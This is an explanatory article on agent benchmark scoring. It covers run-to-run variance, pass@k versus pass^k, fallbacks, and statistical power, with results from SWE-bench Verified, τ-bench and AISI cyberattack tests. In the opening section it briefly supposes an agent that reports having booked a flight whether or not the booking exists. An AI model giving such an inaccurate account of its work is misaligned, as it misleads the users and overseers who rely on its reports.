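# Best-run, average and incomplete results in AI agent benchmarks: how repeated runs, aborted runs and model fallbacks change a reported score

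## What an agent benchmark score is built from

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as searching files, running commands or filling in web forms, and it reads the result of each step before taking the next. An agent benchmark is a published set of tasks for agents, each with a check for whether the agent succeeded. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and researchers use them to compare systems. A score is usually published as a single percentage beside one system's name. That percentage depends on how many times the agent tried each task, which tries the testers counted and which model did the work, so two testers who make different choices can publish different scores for the same agent.

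The model is the trained network. It takes in text and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it cannot open a file on its own. The harness, which some authors call a scaffold, is the program around the model. It supplies prompts and tools, enforces limits on time or steps, and handles retries. The model and harness together form the agent. A benchmark always measures both, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, explains in its definitions.

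A task is a fixed starting situation with a criterion for success. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, is a real issue from a software repository that the agent has to resolve by changing the code. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first prompt to the grade, and a full run is one pass over all 500 tasks. The grader decides whether a run succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified it is a set of automated tests, and elsewhere it may be a second language model with a list of criteria, or a person. The agent's own report of its work is weak evidence for a grader. In an example from Anthropic, an agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

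### A fraction and a name

For a benchmark that grades each run as pass or fail, the score is

$$\text{score of system } X = \frac{\text{runs that passed the grader}}{\text{runs that the testers count}}$$

A tester can change a score's numerator, its denominator or the work credited to the named model without changing the agent. Suppose an agent solves 300 of 500 tasks, or 60 percent. If the tester runs the full benchmark again, gets 310 successes by luck and publishes that run, the score is 62 percent. If the tester instead keeps the original run but leaves out 20 failed attempts that crashed before the agent submitted anything, the score is 300 of 480, or 62.5 percent. The score also rises to 62 percent if the named model declines 20 tasks, an older model takes them over (a fallback) and solves 10, and the tester credits the named model with all 310 successes. Doing all three could raise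 the score to 320 of 480, or 66.7 percent.

None of these choices has to be dishonest, and a benchmark with more than one run per task needs some rule for turning the runs into a score. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark of program optimisation, has three runs per task for most of its agents and publishes, for each task, the run with the middle reward. The model Hy3 scored 11.16, 12.05 and 12.17 percent in the three rounds, but its published score is 9.76, lower than any of them. Under the same rule, GLM-5.3-Flash has a published score of 27.34, higher than its mean of 25.58. The number of tasks included in an average can also change. *RecurSciBench* (2026), which tests agents on scientific research tasks, excludes tasks without a valid run, so an agent's average covers only the tasks on which it produced at least one.

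### Sixty thousand runs on one benchmark

The more scores vary between full runs of an unchanged agent, the more a tester can affect the reported score by choosing among those runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models with openly available weights, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two harnesses, R2E-Gym and their own minimal harness, nano-agent, and tested each of the six resulting agents at two temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token; at temperature 0, the software always takes the token the model rates most probable. Ten full runs of the benchmark's 500 tasks for each agent at each temperature gave 3 × 2 × 2 × 10 × 500 = 60,000 task attempts.

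For each setting, the table gives the mean score of the ten full runs and the run-to-run standard deviation, the usual measure of how much scores vary between full runs with identical settings. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
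| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The means are estimates of pass@1, the probability that a single run solves a task, averaged over tasks. Most papers estimate pass@1 from one full run. In this experiment, the highest and lowest of the ten full runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setting. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature scored from 21.4 to 26.4 percent. A paper that reported the lowest score for an old method and the highest for a new one would show a five-point gain even if the two methods were equally good.

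Setting the temperature to 0 did not lower the standard deviation for any of the six agents, and for four it was higher. Ten full runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, so the rise from 0.7 to 1.2 may be chance, but the absence of any drop is hard to reconcile with the common belief that temperature 0 makes an evaluation repeatable. The paper's abstract gives standard deviations above 1.5 points at temperature 0, which is true for three of the six agents; the others are between 1.0 and 1.5.

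The table also shows why the label on a score has to name the harness as well as the model. Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of the tasks in one harness and 34.9 percent in the other, a gap many times larger than the run-to-run spread. The harnesses differed in design and in how many tool calls they allowed per run (500 in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym).

### Why identical runs differ

The most obvious cause of variation between runs is sampling. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and at any temperature above 0 the software draws one at random. At temperature 0 there is no random draw, but the same prompt often still produces different text because of differences in the arithmetic.

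Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change its value. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of such sums for each token. Its server processes requests from many users together in batches whose size varies with traffic, and the software on the graphics processors (GPUs) splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet hours. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the same chain of causes, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) treats the effect as still a problem in both production systems and offline tests.

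Most of these differences don't affect the output, because the leading token leads by a wide margin, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show an example where a model's answers to the same question diverge at one word. In one answer, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent; in the other, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64. They tested four models with greedy decoding (another name for temperature 0) in twelve configurations, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One small reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across configurations with numbers stored in a common 16-bit format, and zero with 32 bits. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so nine points is fewer than three answers. On MATH500, a larger set, the standard deviation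 for the same model was about one point.

Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the processor. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation for ordinary text generation. It repeated the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on one GPU and got bit-for-bit the same result each time, and only a change of batch size altered it. Yuan and colleagues varied batch size and hardware in their experiments, so their measurements fit the batch-size explanation just as well. If that explanation is right, testers who run a model on their own machines can remove the effect with software that adds in a fixed order whatever the batch size.

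Testers who rent a model over the internet don't have that option, and other conditions can also change between their runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the version of every harness and the name of every model, but they note that the model build, server load and request routing could still have changed between runs.

Tools may also make scores vary between runs. A command that finishes just inside a time limit in one run may miss it in the next. Bjarnason and colleagues list tool execution and timing among the likely causes but did not measure their share. Graders can vary too, especially when the grader is a language model, but the evidence so far suggests that most of the variation comes from the agent's work. *AgentLens* (2026) traced 60.5 percent of the variance in its quality index to formal verification, the check on whether the agent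 had reached the required end state. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka re-ran finished programs from their agents, the new scores matched the originals to within about 0.0002, compared with a typical run-to-run standard deviation of 0.0107.

A small difference between runs can grow over more steps in an agent than in a chatbot that answers a single question, because the agent reads its earlier text and the output of its earlier commands before each new step. In one case that Bjarnason and colleagues followed token by token, Qwen3-32B worked twice at temperature 0 on the same task, adding a method to a class in the web framework Django. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run then searched inside a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke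 the syntax. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

Such early splits were typical. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at its recommended temperature, the median pair of runs diverged at token 5, about half a percent of the way through. Temperature 0 moved that point to token 56, which is still very early in a long run. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) found a compatible result for reasoning strategies, which are different ways of prompting a model to work through a problem. It repeated each configuration 30 times, and the spread of results at temperature 0 was about as wide as at 0.7, and in several cases wider.

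### Which benchmarks vary most

The size of the spread follows largely from how many tasks the agent sometimes solves and sometimes does not. If task *i* has success probability $p_i$, and the runs on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of a full-run score over *N* tasks is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

A task that the agent always or never solves adds nothing to the sum. If the agent had an independent 50% chance of solving each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, σ would be 2.2 points. For a benchmark of only 50 such tasks, it would be 7.1 points.

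This explains why published figures for variation between runs differ so widely. In *AgentLens*, five repeats of one configuration passed 15 of 32 test points every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. *AgentLens* deliberately used a mid-range model to expose such variation. *cua-speedrun* (2026) found much less variation with a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 50 tasks from OSWorld, where an agent operates desktop software. Over five repeats in the standard setup, the agent earned full credit every time on 42 tasks, never on six, and only some of the time on two. A steady score does not prove steady behaviour, because a pass-or-fail test suite can give very different courses of action the same grade, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes.

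At the other extreme, *AgentSWE* (2026) evaluated one unchanged agent four or five times on each of five benchmarks and found standard deviations from 4.5 on τ³ to 20.8 on PinchBench. Scores on single tasks can vary even more. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation, and rankings can hold across runs when the gaps between models are wide. In *Accelerate Bench*, the same two models came first and second in all three rounds, while closely matched models further down swapped places. Rankings are much less reliable when systems are close. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of harness and model 52 times each on a single task, and the typical scatter within one pairing was larger than the spread between the averages of all six.

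Researchers had the same problem years earlier in deep reinforcement learning, where a program learns a game or a movement by trial and reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, and averaged the results in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). The paper also noted that some published results included only the top few of several trials. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reported that every deep reinforcement learning paper it reviewed, including work by the same team, had used five seeds or fewer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that published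 scores had severely overstated or understated the algorithms' average performance. One algorithm, CURL, had looked better than an older one, DER, largely because CURL's developers reported a maximum score where others reported final performance. When DER was scored the same way, it did far better than CURL. The sizes of these effects do not carry over to agent benchmarks, because each run in deep reinforcement learning trains a system from scratch, while each run in an agent benchmark uses a finished model.

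## Choosing which number to report: average, at least once, or every time

A tester who has run an agent several times on each task can turn the passes and failures into a single percentage in three common ways: average over all the runs, credit a task if any run solved it, or credit a task only if every run solved it. These scores can differ by tens of percentage points for the same agent, and different people have good reasons to want each of them.

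### Three scores and how to estimate them

Let $p_i$ again be the probability that a single run solves task *i*, in a benchmark of *N* tasks. If the runs are independent,

$$\text{pass@}1=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i,\qquad \text{pass@}k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right],\qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^k$$

In the middle formula, $(1-p_i)^k$ is the chance that all *k* runs fail, so subtracting it from one gives the chance that at least one succeeds. At *k* = 1 the three scores are equal. For larger *k*, readers need to know *k* to interpret pass@k or pass^k (read "pass hat k"). As *k* grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks that the agent can solve at all, and pass^k falls towards the share that it never fails.

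Pass@k comes from research on code generation. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) showed how to estimate it without bias. The paper used it to score Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with unit tests. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop or an airline.

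Nobody knows $p_i$, so the tester has to estimate the scores from *m* runs of each task, of which $c_i$ succeeded:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{1}{N\binom{m}{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\binom{m-c_i}{k},\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^\wedge k}=\frac{1}{N\binom{m}{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\binom{c_i}{k}$$

Here $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick *k* of the *m* runs, $\binom{m-c_i}{k}$ is the number of picks that contain only failures, and $\binom{c_i}{k}$ is the number that contain only successes. Suppose an agent solves a task in 2 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to pick five runs, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimated pass@5 for that task is 196/252, or 77.8 percent. The estimated pass^5 is zero because only two runs succeeded, so no pick of five can contain only successes. At *k* = 1, both formulas give the plain success rate, $c_i/m$, averaged over the tasks.

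Substituting $c_i/m$ for $p_i$ in the definitions gives biased estimates. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 75 percent and its true pass^2 is 25 percent. In two runs, it will succeed zero, one or two times with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. The substitution then gives a pass@2 of 0, 75 or 100 percent, which averages 62.5, while the counting formula gives 0, 100 or 100 percent, which averages the correct 75. For pass^2, the substitution averages 37.5 percent, which is too high. It therefore makes the agent look less capable with retries, and more dependable, than it is. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, attribute the overestimate of pass^2 to reusing runs, since the substitution in effect draws the same success twice and counts it as two. They also note that zero successes in *m* runs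 do not show that the true probability is zero.

Both formulas need at least *k* runs per task. With exactly *k*, each task can score only 0 or 1, which makes the estimate crude. Milletarì and Kundu derive exact variances for both estimators. For a task with a success probability of 0.8, their formula gives the pass^5 estimate a standard deviation of 0.47 from five runs and 0.29 from ten. With one run per task, pass@1 is the only score available. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen pairings of model and harness on 107 planning and scheduling tasks. Thirteen of the fourteen results come from one full run, and the top two, at 35.51 and 34.58 percent, differ by one task.

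### One agent at 16, 50 and 84 percent

Consider an imaginary agent and a benchmark of 100 tasks. The agent solves 50 of the tasks with probability 0.8 and the other 50 with probability 0.2. Its scores are

$$\text{pass@}1=\tfrac12(0.8+0.2)=50\%$$

$$\text{pass@}5=\tfrac12\left[(1-0.2^5)+(1-0.8^5)\right]=83.6\%$$

$$\text{pass}^\wedge5=\tfrac12\left(0.8^5+0.2^5\right)=16.4\%$$

Nearly all of the pass^5 score comes from the easy half of the benchmark, and the hard half adds only 0.016 points. Retrying helps more on the hard tasks. Of the 33.6 points gained between pass@1 and pass@5, 23.6 come from the hard tasks and 10 from the easy ones.

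The tester has to compute the score for each task first and then average across tasks. Applying the formulas directly to the 50 percent average gives a pass@5 of 96.9 percent and a pass^5 of 3.1 percent. Both are far off because this calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. The scores also depend heavily on *k*. At *k* = 20, the same agent would have a pass@k of 99.4 percent and a pass^k of 0.6 percent.

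Real agents show similar gaps. Bjarnason and colleagues computed all three scores from their ten full runs of SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. If all 500 tasks had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been about 88 percent and pass^5 about half a percent, so some tasks must be much easier for it than others. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was steadier, with a pass@1 of 63.5 percent, a pass@5 of 76.2 percent and a pass^5 of 49.1 percent. The harness affects the gap too. Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 had the largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5 in the experiment, 24.9 points.

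Bjarnason and colleagues advise testers to always report all three scores. All three can be calculated from the same runs, and reporting them together can change the verdict on a new model. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 simulated business tasks. The average success rate rose in all five business areas, by 3.9 to 14.5 points. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 it had almost vanished, while the estimates of pass^k rose. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

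In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern between two finished models. Their agents had to name the component that caused a failure in a large web application, on 90 cases with three full runs each. Moving from GPT-6 Luna to the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 points. But in the two harnesses that let the model investigate over many steps, the share solved in some runs but not others fell from 32–36 percent to 7–8 percent. A reader who saw only the at-least-once share would have concluded that the stronger model barely helped.

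### Best runs, selectors and votes

People often confuse pass@k with the best run, meaning the full run with the highest total. The best run keeps one column of the grid, with its failures, whereas pass@k collects successes from every column. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* has a small example from a set of 48 very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in one full run through the web app and six in another through the research organisation's own harness, so the best run scored 13 percent. The two runs had solved different sets of problems, eight in all, which gives 17 percent for "at least once". It follows that four problems, or 8 percent, fell to both. (The change of harness means that these were not quite repeated runs of one agent.)

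The gap is wider in the results from Bi and colleagues. With Luna in OpenAI's current coding agent, also called Codex, the three full runs scored 62, 69 and 76 percent. The agent solved about 85 percent of the cases at least once and about 50 percent every time.

In best-of-*k* with a selector, the agent makes *k* runs and a rule picks one answer to submit without seeing the grade. Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the unit tests pick the answer. They tested a version of Codex with extra training, which solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5 percent of the problems. Selecting the sample with the highest average log-probability per token gave a score of 44.5 percent, which is about a sixth of the possible gain over one sample. Selecting by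 total log-probability could do slightly worse than picking at random.

A majority vote is a selector that submits the most frequent answer. It works well where answers are easy to compare, such as numbers, and less well for programs, since two correct programs rarely match word for word. If the right answer needs at least three of five votes, the example agent succeeds on 94.2 percent of the easy tasks and 5.8 percent of the hard ones. The average is exactly 50 percent, no better than a single run despite five times the computation, because voting raises the success rate on tasks the agent usually gets right and lowers it on tasks it usually gets wrong. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the right one can win with fewer votes, and the average improves.

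| Score | Question | Who needs it | Example agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | How often does one run succeed? | A user who tries once | 50% |
| pass@5 | How often does at least one of five runs succeed? | A user who can check answers and retry; an evaluator of dangerous capabilities | 83.6% |
| pass^5 | How often do all five runs succeed? | An operator who leaves the agent unattended | 16.4% |
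| Majority vote of five | How often is the most common answer right? | A user who can compare answers but not check them | 50% |
| Best of five full runs | What was the highest total? | Hardly anyone | A few points above 50% |

The best settings for one score may not be the best for another. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature produces more varied samples, which makes it more likely that at least one of the 100 is correct. A tester who tunes the temperature separately for each score is reporting results from two different configurations, and the report should give both settings.

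### When every run has to succeed

Yao and colleagues designed pass^k for work where a failed attempt does damage. Their grader compares the shop's or airline's database at the end of the conversation with the one correct outcome. An agent that refunds the wrong order fails, and in a real shop the refund would already have been paid. In their retail tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61 percent and a pass^8 of about 25 percent, which means that if eight customers brought the same randomly chosen request, the agent would serve all eight correctly about a quarter of the time.

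*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these customer-service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, measures robustness by dividing pass^3 by pass@1, where 1 means perfect consistency. At *k* = 5, this ratio is 0.45 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.77 for Devstral-2 in nano-agent. The ratio depends on skill as well as consistency. An agent with the same success probability *p* on every task has a ratio of $p^{k-1}$, which rises as *p* rises. *SEATauBench* also uses corrected versions of the retail and airline tasks, so its scores are hard to compare with the figures from 2024.

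An operator who only needs to predict the number of failures can use pass@1 alone. A company whose agent handles 1,000 separate requests, spread evenly over the example agent's tasks, should expect 500 failures. A second agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest would fail just as many customers. But its pass^5 would be 50 percent, compared with 16.4 percent for the first agent, and the company could learn which requests to send to human staff. Pass^k is useful because it shows how much of the work an operator could hand over without checking each result.

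### When one success is enough

"At least once" is the right score when the user can easily recognise a correct answer and failed attempts do little harm. It also suits an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can do a task at all.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks the second kind of question about cyberattacks. Its test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. In May, a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed it in 6 of 10, according to the AISI post quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

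Three successes settle the question of existence. They say much less about the rate. For a success rate $\hat p$ in *n* runs, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true probabilities and behaves reasonably in small samples:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, 3 of 10 gives a range of about 11 to 60 percent and 6 of 10 gives about 31 to 83 percent, so the ranges overlap heavily. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two small counts, gives *p* = 0.37, which means a gap this large would not be unusual between two equally good checkpoints. The step from three to six is therefore weak evidence by itself that the newer checkpoint is better. It may well be better, since the same post reports that it completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts,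 when no model had completed it before.

The difference between the April and May counts matters less for an attacker who can try again. The estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts (pass@5) is 92 percent for the April counts and 100 percent for the May counts. The April estimate is uncertain, since the interval of 11 to 60 percent for one attempt becomes about 43 to 99 percent for five. The calculation also assumes that each attempt starts afresh, whereas a failed attack on a real network might alert the defenders.

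Reporting whether a system succeeds at least once is easier to justify in mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A correct proof is worth having however many failed attempts came before it, and the computer can identify it without a human referee.

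The benchmark's official score nevertheless uses one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time (Epoch AI, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent this way, solving 2 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI lists solutions from its other attempts separately, and across all attempts Astra has reportedly solved five problems, or 7.4 percent. The first figure estimates pass@1 at a known price, so it can be compared fairly with other models' scores. The second means that at least five of the problems were within Astra's reach, but it would be a pass@k score only if every problem had received the same number of attempts under the same conditions.

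### The case against pass@k

Critics can object that pass@k doesn't measure what a user receives, which is one answer, or five with no indication of which is right. The oracle in the definition is the benchmark's grader, and users seldom have one. *ORAgentBench*, for instance, grades its planning tasks with hidden validators, so a company with a real scheduling problem could not use them to pick the good plan out of five. Milletarì and Kundu add that retries can be undesirable on long tasks, where each one takes substantial time and computation.

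The objection is right about any pass@k score reported without a cost or a way to check the answers. With both, the score describes a result that a user could get. Suppose the example agent's user checks each answer and stops at the first correct one, or after five attempts. On 100 tasks, this takes about 231 runs and solves 83.6 tasks, compared with 100 runs and 50 solved tasks for a single try at each. Each additional solved task takes about 3.9 more runs. One official attempt at all 68 Erdős problems can cost up to $20,400, and a pass@10 score could cost ten times that.

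The user's check also has to be reliable. If it accepts every correct answer but lets through one wrong answer in ten, the example agent's user ends up with a correct answer on 77.6 percent of tasks, a wrong answer that passed the check on 12.7 percent, and no answer on the rest. The score of 83.6 percent does not reflect those wrong answers, so a user with a weak test suite may prefer an agent with a lower pass@5 and a higher pass@1.

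The objection is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because the evaluator isn't predicting what a customer will receive, and an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. Reports should still give the token limit beside the number of completions. AISI allowed 100 million tokens in its April test, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that performance was still rising at that limit. Three completions in ten attempts is therefore the result at that limit, and an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

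## Deciding how many runs to make

More runs make an average score more precise, but they cost money, and for some purposes they soon stop helping. The right number depends on what the score is meant to describe. A developer who has changed an agent's prompt may only want to know whether it now does better on the benchmark's 500 tasks. A company choosing an agent usually cares about similar tasks outside the benchmark. Both can use the same runs, but their margins of error will be very different.

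### Luck in the runs and luck in the tasks

An average score can miss the true value because the agent had lucky or unlucky runs. It can also miss because the benchmark happens to contain easier or harder tasks than others of the same kind. Let $p_i$ again be the probability that one run solves task *i*, with *N* tasks and *m* runs of each. The between-task variance, $\sigma_b^2$, measures how much $p_i$ differs from task to task. The mean within-task variance, $\mu_w$, is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ and measures how much the result changes between runs of the same task. The variance of the average score is then

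$$\text{for new tasks of the same kind: } \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\mu_w}{Nm}\qquad\qquad \text{for the fixed task set: } \frac{\mu_w}{Nm}$$

The square root of either variance is a standard error, and a 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. With one run per task, the fixed-set standard error is the run-to-run standard deviation.

For the example agent, which solves half of its 100 tasks with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.3² = 0.09 and $\mu_w$ is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

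| Full runs | Standard error for new tasks | Standard error for the fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 3.1 points | 0.9 points |
| No limit | 3.0 points | 0 |

No number of repeats brings the standard error for new tasks below 3.0 points, because the 100 tasks are only a sample of those the benchmark could have contained. Adding tasks also reduces the error, and one run on each of 200 such tasks gives 3.5 points, the same as 500 runs spread over the original 100. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each pairing 52 times on one task, which gives no information about how the agents would do on a second.

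A tester can calculate the standard error for new tasks from a single full run, because $\sigma_b^2+\mu_w$ equals $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average score. For a score of 50 percent on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.25/100), or 5.0 points. Calculating the fixed-set error requires at least two runs per task, since one pass or fail doesn't show whether the agent would do the same again.

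Published error bars differ in which sources of variance they include. *RecurSciBench* uses only the variance between runs, so its error bars measure uncertainty only for its own tasks. On this benchmark, the agent EvoScientist scored 0.5053 ± 0.0058 in its initial state and 0.5090 ± 0.0035 in an "evolved" state. The gain of 0.0037 is about half its standard error, so it is unproven even for those tasks.

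### Two studies that seem to disagree

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 runs. The paper concludes that unlimited repeats could narrow the interval for new problems by 14 percent for the median model and by 23 percent at most. Repeats help so little because results seldom varied between runs; on average, about 80 percent of problems had the same result in all five. For 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking by score, the data still could not show at the 95 percent level which model would do better on new problems.

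These were single answers at a temperature of 0.3, with no tools and no second step. Zhou and colleagues expect a higher limit for benchmarks with more problems of medium difficulty, and they leave open what happens at higher temperatures.

Bjarnason and colleagues seem to give the opposite advice. Their power analysis, a calculation of how much data a test needs to detect a difference of a given size, calls for

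$$m \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

full runs of each agent, where Δ is the true difference in score and σ the run-to-run standard deviation. For a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. At a σ of 1.5 points, the median in their experiment, a 2-point gain takes about 9 full runs of each agent and a 1-point gain takes 36. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, that is 9,000 and 36,000 runs for the two agents together. The answer is sensitive to σ. At the lowest value in the experiment, 0.7, a 1-point gain takes 8 full runs, and at the highest, 1.8, it takes 51. The formula also treats σ as known, so when it says that one or two full runs are enough for a large gap, the tester is relying on a σ measured elsewhere.

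The results are compatible because they concern different questions. Every full run in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues used the same 500 tasks, so their σ contains no between-task variance, and the calculation applies only to finding out which agent is better on those tasks. The 23 percent limit and the 12 unresolved pairs concern new problems.

The LeetCode data provide both answers. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6 percent, with an interval 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 points wide for the 99 problems in the set. Combining the published fixed-set intervals for each pair of neighbours suggests that about nine of the 15 pairs differ on the 99 problems, compared with three on new ones. Repeated runs have the same limit on SWE-bench Verified. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, an average of 63.5 percent and a σ of 1.1 points imply a standard error for new tasks of at least 1.9 points,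 however many full runs the tester makes. Thirty-six full runs could therefore establish a 1-point lead on the benchmark without showing which agent would lead on another 500 issues.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a hard task pulls down both scores, and much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out of the difference. For agents A and B with *m* runs of each task, the variance of the difference for new tasks is

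$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{N}+\frac{\mu_{w,A}+\mu_{w,B}}{Nm}$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance across tasks of the gap between the two agents' success probabilities. For the fixed set, only the part with *m* remains. Pairing brings no gain there, because the two agents' luck in their runs is independent, and that is why the unpaired test in the power analysis is adequate for its purpose.

Suppose a second agent is 5 points better than the example agent on every task, so its success probabilities are 0.85 and 0.25. If each agent had five runs on its own sample of 100 tasks, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 4.9 points, and a 5-point gain could not be distinguished from luck. If both agents ran on the same 100 tasks, the standard error would be 2.5 points. Because the gain is the same on every task, $\sigma_d^2$ is zero, and further repeats would keep reducing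 the standard error.

Real gains vary from task to task. Milletarì and Kundu tested their Qwen model on 104 booking tasks before and after training. The success rate rose on 62 tasks and fell on 24, and the average rose from 53.4 to 62.7 percent. Each average has a standard error above 3 points. If the two averages came from unrelated sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 4.8 points, but the paper reports 1.1. Using the same tasks both times can explain only part of that reduction. With 20 runs per task, random variation between runs would by itself produce an error of 1.1, so the published figure appears to leave out how much the gain varies between tasks and to describe only those 104 tasks. With 62 rises and 24 falls, there is little doubt that the model improved, but the size of the gain on other booking tasks is less certain than ±1.1 suggests.

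A paired bootstrap estimates the error for new tasks without a formula. The tester draws *N* tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, takes both agents' results on those tasks and records the difference between their averages. After repeating this a few thousand times, the tester takes the middle 95 percent of the recorded differences as the interval. If tasks come in related groups, such as the 16 scenarios that *AgentLens* runs with two simulated users each, the tester should draw whole groups. Pairing does not resolve every comparison. Zhou and colleagues drew the same problems for all models, and 12 pairs of models still remained unresolved.

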